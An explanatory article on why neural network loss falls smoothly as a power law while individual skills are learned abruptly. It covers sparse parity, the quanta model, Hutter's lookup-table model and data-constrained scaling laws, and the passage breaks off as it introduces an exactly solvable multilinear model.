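# Solvable models in which each skill is learned abruptly while total loss falls smoothly

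## Background: smooth loss curves, sudden abilities and the parity puzzle

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training gradually tunes those numbers on examples until the function predicts well. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained to predict the next word of a text. As engineers build larger models and train them on more text, the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, regular enough that people can forecast it before the training run. Yet particular abilities can be absent at one model size and present at the next, which is hard to reconcile with the smooth fall in error.

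In the 2020s several research groups built small mathematical models that produce both effects together. These models treat a prediction problem as a collection of separate skills, some needed for nearly every example and others for hardly any. The network learns each skill fairly suddenly, at different times for different skills, and the total error falls smoothly. Some of the models can be solved exactly, giving a formula for how much of each skill the network has learned at any moment of training.

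### Loss, parameters and training steps

The loss measures prediction error. A language model works with tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, an even spread over 1,000 candidates gives 6.9, and a correct prediction made with certainty gives 0. The test loss is the average over text that the model did not see in training. Other problems use other losses, such as the squared difference between output and target.

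A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, works out which way to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. These directions come from the gradient of the loss, so the procedure is called gradient descent.

If every training batch is fresh, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the network instead makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset, the two can vary separately. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by default trained for 250,000 steps on batches of about half a million tokens. That comes to some 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 23 billion, or about six passes. With a fixed dataset, a network may fail to learn a skill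 because it trains for too few steps or because the dataset contains too few examples.

### The smooth curve

A power law is a relation of the form y = A·x^(−c), where c is the exponent. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by the same amount, whatever the starting value of x. If c = 0.5, for example, each quadrupling of the data halves the loss, so a loss of 2.0 after 1,000 examples falls to 1.0 after 4,000, 0.5 after 16,000 and 0.25 after 64,000. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − c·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −c on axes where each mark stands for ten times the one before.

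No model can predict text perfectly, so real loss curves level off at a floor, and the power law describes only the excess loss above it. A plot of the raw loss bends towards the horizontal as it nears the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical fit because different regimes can have different slopes.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language, images and speech on subsets of the data that roughly doubled in size, over two to three orders of magnitude. In all four domains, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones lay between about 0.07 and 0.35, with language models at the low end. Changing the architecture raised or lowered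 the error but didn't change the exponent. The power law also required a minimum amount of data, since image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did no better than guessing.

Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws relating language models' loss to three resources. The table shows what their exponents imply under their formulas, which have no floor term.

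| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling the resource | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 of its old value | about 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.97 | about 1,000,000-fold |

These exponents are tiny. The fit puts the loss of a million-parameter model at about 4.0 and that of a billion-parameter model at about 2.4. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the result was influential because it held over a wide range, which lets engineers predict the loss of an expensive model from cheaper ones. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and again found power laws in training steps, data and model size.

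### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the second observation in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Their standard example is two- and three-digit arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, where the score jumped. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model family, jumped at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

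It is hard to tell from those plots how sudden the jumps are, because each point is a separate model and the sizes are far apart. PaLM's jump on the word-meaning test, for example, came between models of 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, with none in between. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing scoring creates much of the apparent suddenness. But abrupt learning also occurs within single training runs, where researchers can follow it step by step. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites the language model BERT, which improved abruptly when specific internal components learned syntactic structure.

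The standard mathematical description of such a jump is the sigmoid, or S-curve. If r is the fraction of a skill that the network has learned by time t, then

r(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ))),

where τ is the moment at which half the skill is in place and λ sets how steep the rise is. The curve follows from a simple rule: the rate of learning is proportional both to what the network has already learned and to what remains, so dr/dt = λ·r·(1 − r). Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, contrasts this with a rate proportional only to what remains. That gives an exponential curve, which is steepest at the very start and has no plateau.

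The plateau of the sigmoid is partly an illusion. In units of 1/λ, going from 0.1% to 1% of the skill takes 2.3 units of time, from 1% to 10% takes 2.4, and from 10% to 50% takes 2.2. Learning proceeds at a steady multiplicative pace throughout, but only the last stretch is large enough to notice. Wang and colleagues found that S-curves also fit the loss on individual tokens in their language models, which stays high, drops within a short interval and then flattens out. They use the sigmoid as a convenient description without claiming it is the exact law.

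### The sparse parity problem

To study such a jump in isolation, researchers need a task that a network has either solved or not solved, and they usually use sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits. The correct answer is 1 if the bits at m fixed positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number. The network is not given the positions.

Suppose the input is the ten-bit string 1011001011 and the hidden positions are 3, 7 and 8. The bits there are 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2, an even number, so the answer is 0. Flipping the bit at position 8 changes the answer to 1, but the answer stays 0 if the bit at position 1 is flipped instead.

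The puzzle is hard because a nearly right guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 7 and 8 and a learner guesses 3, 7 and 10. Its answer is correct exactly when the bits at positions 8 and 10 are equal, which happens half the time, the same rate as for a guess with all three positions wrong. With 50 bits and three hidden positions there are 19,600 candidate sets. About 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right one, since each rules out roughly half the remaining candidates. The difficulty is computational, at least for methods that learn from average correlations, as gradient descent does. For these methods, the work grows roughly as n^m for n bits and m hidden positions.

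Neural networks solve it anyway. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained some fifteen kinds of network on fresh batches, with 10 to 30 bits and two to four hidden positions. Every kind reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of the trials at some learning rate. Nearly all the training curves had the same shape, a long stretch at chance level and then a rapid fall in the error. (Wide networks with a polynomial activation function were the exception: their error fell from the start.)

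The network does not seem to find the answer by random search. If it did, some runs would succeed early by luck, but over a million trials none did. Making the network enormously wide, which would give a random search more chances, did not bring a matching speed-up either.

The explanation is that the gradient slightly favors the hidden bits from the first step. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity is a product of m numbers. The push on a neuron's weight for one input bit depends on how the correct answer, multiplied by that bit, correlates with whether the neuron is switched on. Multiplying by one of the hidden m bits cancels that bit and leaves a parity of m − 1 bits, while multiplying by any other bit gives a parity of m + 1 bits. The neuron's on-off state correlates weakly with both, but more strongly with the shorter parity, so the weights on the hidden bits get a slightly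 larger push. For 100 bits and four hidden positions, the difference is on the order of one in a thousand, and it takes roughly a million examples to distinguish it from noise. Barak and colleagues prove this for one type of network with random-sign starting weights and very large batches, and give numerical evidence for others.

Accuracy barely moves in the meantime, and a stripped-down network from the same paper makes it possible to calculate why. It splits the input into m equal blocks, each with one hidden position, forms a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. All weights start at 1. With unlimited data and very small steps, the weights on irrelevant bits stay put, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For m = 3 this means dw/dt = w², with the solution w = 1/(1 − t). If the blocks have 100 bits each, the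 99 irrelevant bits in a block add up to random noise of typical size 10, and w has to outgrow that noise before the network's answers are any use:

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.1% |

The weight grows the whole time, and it grows faster as it gets larger. With three or more hidden positions, this network gets at least 49% of its answers wrong for a fraction of the time to solution that approaches one as the blocks get longer.

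These results hold for fresh data. When the networks made repeated passes over a small fixed dataset, they first memorised the training examples and only much later solved the puzzle for new examples, a delay known as grokking.

### How staggered steps add up

The last ingredient is a rule for how often each skill comes up. One such rule comes from word counts. In a large body of English text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern known as Zipf's law. More generally, in a Zipf distribution the frequency of the item at rank k follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), and a smaller α gives rare items a larger share of the total. With α = 0.4, the top item accounts for 32% of cases and the hundredth for 0.05%, yet the items beyond the hundredth still make up 13%. Many theorists trace the power laws in the loss to power laws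 of this kind in the data. These are unlikely to be the only source, since Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, obtained scaling laws from networks that learned random walks on graphs, with no power law in the data's correlations.

Suppose a prediction problem consists of many skills with Zipf frequencies, and the network learns each along its own S-curve, the common ones first because they appear in more examples. The average loss is the sum of the losses on the separate skills, each weighted by its frequency. After the first few skills, no single jump is large enough to show in that sum, and new jumps begin before earlier ones have finished, so the total falls smoothly. The shape of the curve depends on the frequencies. Novikov shows that equally frequent situations, each mastered the first time it is met, give an exponential curve, while power-law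 frequencies give a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into an explicit hypothesis about what neural networks learn, with jumps so sharp that a skill is either present or absent.

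## The quanta model: a counting argument that turns all-or-nothing skills into a power law

Michaud and colleagues start from the variety of things that predicting internet text requires. Continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, because there are too many sums to memorise, and continuing a conversation between two physicists takes some physics. Their quantization hypothesis makes three claims about such abilities:

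1. The knowledge and skills that a prediction problem requires form a list of separate units, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. An optimally trained network learns the most useful ones first, so scaling up only takes it further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which examples need the quanta follow a power law.

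They offer these as informal conjectures. The derivation also assumes that each example depends on at most one quantum. They call such examples monogenic, by analogy with traits controlled by a single gene, and call examples that depend on several quanta polygenic. They suspect that most predictions in real text are polygenic, but assuming that every example is monogenic reduces the loss to a simple sum.

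### The loss after n skills

Suppose an example that needs quantum k has an average loss of b before the network learns that quantum and a smaller loss of a afterwards, with the same a and b for every k. A share p_k of examples needs quantum k, so a network with the first n quanta has the average loss

L_n = a·(p_1 + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The frequencies add up to 1, which allows a simplification:

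L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The a in front is the floor, L_∞, which the loss would reach if the network learned everything. The excess above it is b − a times the share of examples whose quantum is still missing. Now put in the power law, p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1), where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. An integral approximates the sum of the missing terms, since the area under k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. The result is

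L_n − L_∞ ≈ (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α).

So the excess loss is a power law in the number of skills, with the frequency exponent α as its exponent.

The formula also gives the size of the steps that make up the smooth loss curve. Learning quantum n lowers the loss by (b − a)·p_n, which is about α/n of the remaining excess loss. With α = 1, the hundredth quantum removes about 1% of that excess and the thousandth about 0.1%.

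### From skills to parameters, examples and steps

Engineers cannot set n directly. They choose the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training, and converting each of these into n requires a separate assumption.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for n = N/C quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

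For data scaling, the assumption is that the network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that need it (τ here is a count of examples, not the midpoint of an S-curve). A set of D examples contains about D·p_k that need quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. Since p_n falls as n^(−(α+1)), n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Excess loss scales as n^(−α), so it falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Changing τ rescales D but does not change the exponent.

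When every batch is fresh, the limit may be training time instead. If a quantum comes up in a share p_k of examples, only that share of each batch pushes the network towards learning it, so a natural guess is that learning it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. Under that guess, the algebra and the exponent, α/(α+1), are the same as for the threshold. In the paper's parity experiments, the time rose somewhat more slowly than 1/p_k.

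The scaling exponent is smaller for data than for parameters because each further skill is rarer than the one before. Doubling the number of skills requires twice the parameters but 2^(α+1) times the examples.

This example uses α = 1 and τ = 100. The constant ζ(2) is 1.645, so the most common skill appears in 61% of examples and skill k appears in a fraction 0.61/k² of them.

| Skill rank | Share of examples that need it | Training examples required | Excess loss left once the network has it |
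|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 160 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 16,000 | 5.8% |
| 78 | 0.01% | 1 million | 0.77% |
| 200 | 0.0015% | 6.6 million | 0.30% |
| 780 | 0.0001% | 100 million | 0.078% |

The model learns about 78 skills from a million examples and about 780 from 100 million, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the excess loss tenfold. This is a power law with exponent 1/2, the value given by α/(α+1). The model has not learned skill 200 at a million examples and learns it near 6.6 million. Its score on a test of that skill alone would then jump from zero to perfect, while the total excess loss would drop by about half a percent.

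### The relation between the two exponents

Because α is the exponent for parameters and α/(α+1) the one for data, the unknown α drops out and leaves a relation between two measurable quantities. If α_N is the exponent for parameters and α_D the one for data, then

α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1).

Data should therefore always have the smaller exponent. Some other theories of scaling predict that the two are equal.

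Michaud and colleagues checked this against exponents that a literature review had collected from many earlier studies. In one large set, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of the points had α_D below α_N, as the model requires. The exponents from the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla language model were slightly closer to the quanta relation than to equality. But the points scatter widely, and some of the studies may have measured the exponent for training steps instead of data. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the evidence is too messy to support or contradict the model.

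Language models are a particularly poor place to test the predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, and few measurements could resolve a difference of 0.005. They measured 0.095 for data, which is above the parameter exponent instead of below it. On Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083, which implies 0.077 for training steps. They measured values from 0.037 to 0.06, which are below the parameter exponent, as predicted, but too low. The floor also complicates the test, because the relation concerns the excess loss, and a fit that omits or misplaces the floor gives a different exponent.

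### An earlier model with one sighting per skill

Much of the data argument predates the quanta model. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model that could produce the small exponents found in deep learning. Models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically give exponents of 1/2 or 1 once data is plentiful, so he conjectured that explaining smaller exponents requires data of unlimited complexity.

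In his model each example is one item from an infinite list, such as a word, and the item fully determines the correct label. The learner is a lookup table that answers correctly if the item has appeared before and fails if it hasn't. The chance of an error after D examples is the chance that the next item is new:

E(D) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D.

Each term is the probability of meeting item k now, multiplied by the probability of having missed it D times. The second factor is close to 0 when p_k is much larger than 1/D and close to 1 when p_k is much smaller. The error is therefore roughly the total frequency of the items with p_k below 1/D. For Zipf frequencies this gives D^(−α/(α+1)), the same law as the threshold argument with τ = 1. With α = 0.1 the exponent is 0.091, not far from Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 for data.

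Hutter also worked out the error for other frequency distributions, and among these cases only Zipf frequencies, the kind of power law assumed in the third hypothesis, give the small exponents. Equally common items give an exponential curve, as in Novikov's analysis. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error is still a power law, but its exponent is 1, far steeper than anything measured on language.

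He then took the first 20,469 words of a book and computed the learning curve for classifying them. The power law fitted reasonably well over moderate amounts of data but failed further out. A real text has a finite vocabulary, so the error falls faster than any power law once the learner has met nearly every word. The quanta model would fail in the same way if the list of skills were finite.

The lookup table can't generalise to an item it has never seen, and the model doesn't include network size. Hutter called it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning and did not know whether the link between α and the data exponent would hold outside it. It is still used as a baseline. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares it with the case where a hidden hierarchy of rules generates the data and the basic learning curve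 is S-shaped in the number of examples.

### Why a higher threshold makes the curve steadier

Hutter's power law holds for the average over many runs. At each step a run produces only one right or wrong answer, so when the expected error is 1%, seeing the curve clearly takes well over a hundred runs. Averaging the errors along one run removes most of this noise, and in his Zipf case a single run was enough to show the curve after about 500 examples.

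Chance also determines which rare items the training set contains, and this matters even with a perfect test. If a skill appears in a share p_k of examples and has a threshold of one, the wait to learn it averages 1/p_k examples, with an equally large standard deviation. With a threshold of 100, the wait averages 100/p_k examples, but the standard deviation is only 10/p_k because short and long gaps largely cancel. In general, for a threshold of τ, the standard deviation is 1/√τ of the average wait.

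In the earlier example, with α = 1 and a million examples, some skills are uncertain, meaning they have between a 2.5% and a 97.5% chance of having enough examples. With τ = 100, these are the skills ranked from about 71 to 86. With τ = 1, they run from about rank 400 to rank 4,900. The narrower range at τ = 100 shows why Michaud and colleagues, who name Hutter's model as arguably the closest to theirs, say that a threshold well above one lowers the variance of the scaling curve. A higher threshold also makes it far easier to predict when a given skill will appear.

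### Skills that save different amounts of loss

The derivation gave every skill the same reduction in loss, b − a. Michaud and colleagues work out two alternatives in which each quantum is for predicting one particular token. A network without the quantum predicts that token using only its overall frequency, so its loss is −log p_k, which is larger for rarer tokens.

Suppose first that learning the quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a constant factor. The loss then falls by the logarithm of that factor, which is the same for every k, so the pure power law still holds with the same exponent but a different floor.

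If learning the quantum instead removes the loss entirely, the saving is −log p_k, which grows with the logarithm of the rank. The excess loss then has two parts, one proportional to n^(−α) and the other to n^(−α)·log n. The logarithmic part is the larger of the two when n is large, so Michaud and colleagues' claim that it can be ignored for very large n is wrong as stated. The slope on logarithmic axes tends to −α, but slowly. For α = 1, the apparent exponent is 0.83 at a hundred skills and 0.93 at a million. For α = 0.1, which is nearer the range of language models, it is 0.04 at a hundred skills and 0.06 at a million. Reading the frequency exponent directly off such a curve would give a value well below the true one.

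### When parameters and data both run short

In the counting argument, parameters and data each limit the number of skills a network can learn, and the lower limit applies. If each skill in the worked example took 1,000 parameters, then with a million training examples a network of 78,000 parameters would do exactly as well as one of 78 million. Michaud and colleagues concede that, in practice, larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, so one resource can partly substitute for the other.

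A training run wastes neither parameters nor data when the two ceilings are equal, which requires the data to grow as N^(α+1). For α near 0.1, this is almost proportional to the size of the network. That roughly matches the advice in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study to increase parameters and training tokens at comparable rates.

A better joint law needs to shift gradually from one ceiling to the other. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested one for when text is scarce but computing power is not. They started from the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β, where E is the floor, U is the number of distinct training tokens (which the model may read many times), and A and B are fitted constants. Because this law adds the two penalties, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for small and large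 models. In their experiments, larger models benefited more, presumably because a small model has no capacity left to learn from the extra text.

The quanta version, which builds on a 2026 essay by Michaud, combines the two limits before taking the power:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α.

The expression in brackets is 1/n, up to a constant. One term is the reciprocal of the number of skills the parameters alone would allow, and the other is the reciprocal of the number the data alone would allow. If each resource alone would allow 100 skills, the network learns 50, because 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. The loss falls as N^(−α) with unlimited data and as U^(−α/(1+α)) with unlimited parameters, as in the counting argument.

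Xu and colleagues also fitted a more flexible version called SoftQ,

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

in which ρ sets how sharp the handover is. At ρ = 1 it reduces to the quanta law, and as ρ grows it approaches the original pair of hard ceilings.

They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits memorisation. They compared the laws with a seven-constant formula by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that discounts repeated data. In a harder test, they fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the 400-million-token runs. They also fitted all four laws to an independent set of runs by Kim and colleagues.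 The errors below are root-mean-square errors in the loss, which lay between 3.3 and 3.7 for the runs on 100 million tokens.

| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Predicting the 400-million-token runs | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
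| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law has half the error of Chinchilla's with one fewer constant, and SoftQ's error is lower still. Chinchilla's errors follow the pattern expected from adding the penalties. At 400 million tokens, it predicted a loss 0.06 too low for the smallest model and losses that were too high for the two largest.

The fits are also evidence against hard ceilings. SoftQ's fitted ρ was 0.80 on the team's own runs and 1.45 on Kim and colleagues' runs. If each resource alone would allow 100 skills, the network would learn about 42 at the first value and about 62 at the second, whereas hard ceilings would let it learn all 100.

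The support for quanta themselves is weaker, because the law depends only on the total n and would have the same form if n measured a continuous kind of knowledge. The fitted constants also do not behave like measurements of skill frequencies. Fitting SoftQ gave an α of 0.14 and a floor of 0.31 on one set of runs, and an α of 0.59 and a floor of 2.44 on the other. When Xu and colleagues left out the 400-million-token runs, the fitted floor dropped to nearly zero, and the predictions were still good. Over a fourfold range of data and a twentyfold range of model size, a lower floor with a smaller exponent can produce nearly the same curve as a higher floor with a larger exponent.

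## Small networks trained on hundreds of parity tasks

Nobody has a list of the skills that real text requires or knows how often each one comes up, so fitting a law to the loss cannot establish whether separate skills produce it. Michaud and colleagues therefore built a dataset, multitask sparse parity, for which they chose the skills and their frequencies. It mixes hundreds of parity tasks, each with its own hidden positions.

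### The dataset

Each input is a string of control bits followed by task bits. Each task has one control bit, and exactly one control bit is 1, which marks the active task. Each task bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before training, the experimenter picks a random subset of task-bit positions for each task, and these subsets stay fixed. The correct answer is the parity of the task bits in the active task's subset, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

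Take a small version with four tasks, ten task bits and subsets of three. Suppose that task 2 has the subset {3, 7, 8} and task 3 has {1, 4, 10}. In the input

0100 1011001011

the second control bit is on, so the answer depends on task bits 3, 7 and 8. These are 1, 1 and 0, an even number of ones, and the answer is 0. If the control bits were 0010 and the task bits the same, the relevant bits would be 1, 1 and 1, and the answer would be 1. The network receives only the string and the answer. Training has to reveal both that the first four bits select a puzzle and which positions each puzzle uses.

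The tasks have Zipf frequencies, with the list cut off at the last task. The main experiment used 500 tasks, 100 task bits, subsets of three and α = 0.4, which makes each input 600 bits long. There are 161,700 possible subsets for each task. An average task bit belongs to about 15 of the 500 subsets and is noise for the other 485 tasks. Since all the subsets have the same size, the tasks are equally hard and differ only in how often they come up:

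| Task rank | Share of examples | Examples in a batch of 20,000 | Examples in a dataset of 10,000 | Examples in a dataset of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 6,900 | 3,400 | 1.7 million |
| 10 | 1.4% | 270 | 140 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 0.055% | 11 | 5 | 2,700 |
| 500 | 0.0057% | 1 | fewer than 1 | 290 |

Only one control bit is on at a time, so every example is monogenic. A network that has not solved a task can do no better on it than an even guess, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit. Once it has solved the task, the loss can fall to zero. If the network guesses evenly on every unsolved task, its mean loss in bits is the share of examples whose task is unsolved. This is the quanta formula with b = 1 and a = 0.

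### The 2023 experiment

The networks had a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

In the experiments on training time and network size, each network trained for 200,000 steps on fresh batches of 20,000 examples, or 4 billion examples in all. The hidden layer ranged from 10 to 500 neurons, or roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters. The experiments on data used one network, wide enough that its size was not the limit, trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The recorded result for each of these runs comes from the step where the mean test loss was lowest, a practice called early stopping.

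During training, the test loss on each task sat on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the mean loss fell smoothly. The mean loss also fell smoothly as the amount of data or the network's width increased, though each task had a rough minimum amount of data and a rough minimum width needed to learn it. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency.

Mean loss followed a power law in all three resources. Michaud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other values of α, in 467 runs, and found that the exponents did not follow the formulas exactly:

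| Resource | Predicted exponent at α = 0.4 | Measured at α = 0.4 | At other values of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (width) | 0.40 | about 0.40, with noise | too small at small α, too large at large α |
| Training steps | 0.29 | 0.45 | consistently too large |
| Training examples | 0.29 | about 0.29 | much too large at small α |

### Why rare tasks arrived early

The prediction for steps assumes that the time to learn a task is proportional to 1/p_k, where p_k is the task's frequency. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as learned once its test loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that the number of steps this took scaled as p_k^(−0.81). Task 100 is about 630 times rarer than task 1, so it should have taken about 630 times as long to learn, but on the fitted curve it takes only about 185 times as long. Rare tasks are therefore learned sooner than the theory predicts, and the loss falls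 faster.

The choice of optimiser probably explains this. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, 2025) argues that the 1/p_k rule makes sense only for plain gradient descent, where a task with a tenth of the examples contributes a tenth as much to the gradient. Adam's rescaling partly makes up for a small gradient. When Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rare one took only about twice as long to learn. In the extreme case, the network learns the tasks one after another and spends the same time on each, however rare it is. The number of tasks learned is then proportional to the number of steps, and the step exponent rises from α/(α+1) to α.

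Liu and colleagues then reran the 500-task experiment with four settings of Adam, which differ in how many past steps the optimiser averages over when it estimates the direction and size of each gradient. The step and width exponents both depended on the setting. The width exponent was consistently lower when Adam averaged gradient size over about 10 steps than over the default of about 1,000. For the settings that trained best, both exponents tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α, or 0.29 to 0.40 at α = 0.4. No setting matched either formula exactly.

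This is a problem for the quanta model, in which skill frequencies alone determine the exponents. If the optimiser's settings can change the exponent even when the frequencies are known and constant, then it is risky to infer skill frequencies from a language model's loss curve.

The faster learning of rare tasks also explains less than half of the discrepancy. If learning time scales as p_k^(−0.81), the counting argument gives a step exponent of 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4) = 0.35, compared with the predicted 0.29 and the measured 0.45.

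Much of the rest of the discrepancy may arise because the formula assumes infinitely many tasks, and here there are only 500. With a finite number of tasks, the loss falls faster than a power law, as it did with Hutter's finite vocabulary. A network that has solved one task still has 65% of the loss left, and a network that has solved 100 has 6.5% left. This tenfold drop for a hundredfold increase in solved tasks gives an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Combining that exponent with the measured learning times gives a step exponent of 0.44 over the first hundred tasks, nearly the measured value.

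### Why the data curve was too steep

For the data runs, Michaud and colleagues suspect that early stopping explains why the loss departed from the theory. They counted every task a network eventually learned, including those it learned after the step with the lowest mean test loss. This count grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory requires. But they recorded the loss at that step, before the network had learned some of those tasks.

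The lowest loss probably came so early because of memorisation. Identifying one subset among 161,700 takes about 17 examples. A dataset of 10,000 has that many examples for only the first 44 tasks or so, and gradient descent needs far more than the minimum. On the rarer tasks, a network can still memorise the few examples it has and then give confident wrong answers to new ones, which produce a higher loss than an even guess would. The mean test loss can therefore start to rise while the network is still learning to solve further tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained without regularisation (a penalty to discourage memorisation), and they think this caused the misfit.

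The finite list of tasks is another possible explanation. It also fits the correct task count, because it changes how much loss remains after n tasks are learned without changing n. Cutting the list short steepens the loss curve most at small α, where task frequencies fall off slowly, and the data exponents were also furthest off there. If the list were infinite, about half of the examples would need a task ranked after the 500th at α = 0.1, compared with 7% at α = 0.4 and 0.1% at α = 1. Training with a penalty on memorisation or using a much longer list of tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

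### Why the width curve was noisy

The plot of loss against network width was rougher than the plot of loss against the amount of training data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights influence which tasks a network learns. The runs that varied the amount of data avoided this problem because they all used the same network size and random seed. Averaging several seeds at each width would show how much of the scatter comes from the starting weights.

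The finite list of tasks can't explain how the width exponent varied with α. It should make the exponent too large at small α, but the measured exponent was too small there. Something must have kept the wider networks from learning as many extra tasks as their size allowed. Michaud and colleagues suspect that width affects both how well the optimisation works and how many tasks fit. The agreement at α = 0.4 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from two errors cancelling.

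### How far the result reaches

Much of the quantization hypothesis was true of this dataset by construction. Michaud and colleagues built it from separate tasks, with one task per example and task frequencies that follow a power law. But the networks could have improved on all the tasks gradually and together, or learned them in an order unrelated to frequency. The abrupt learning, its order and the smooth power law in the total loss are therefore real findings. Together they show that staggered jumps can produce a power law in a trained network when the data have this structure.

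Michaud and colleagues offer the experiment only as a proof of concept, and it cannot establish that natural data have the same structure. Parity is also close to the best case for abrupt learning, because a nearly right guess does not lower the loss. For many language skills, partial knowledge does help. Someone who knows half the vocabulary of French can predict French text better than someone who knows none, so the loss on such a skill could fall gradually. Real skills presumably also differ in difficulty, whereas only frequency could set the order in this experiment. A common but hard skill might therefore be learned after a rarer, easier one.

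The counting argument takes the time to learn each task as an input, first guessed as 1/p_k and then measured as p_k^(−0.81), rather than deriving it from the equations of gradient descent. It also can't describe the shape of the drop, because it treats a quantum as either present or absent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, point out that the 2023 work established no link between the network's training dynamics and the quanta model. To make that link, they replaced the network with a simpler model that has each parity function built in, so gradient descent only adjusts how strongly the model uses each one.

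## The multilinear model: an exact learning curve for every skill

Nam and colleagues represent each parity task by a function g_k. On an input from task k, g_k is +1 if the relevant bits contain an even number of ones and −1 if they contain an odd number. On an input from any other task, g_k is 0. For example, if an input comes from task 2 and its relevant bits are 1, 1 and 0, then g_2 = +1 and every other g is 0.

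The model's output is a weighted sum of these functions, and each weight is the product of two adjustable numbers:

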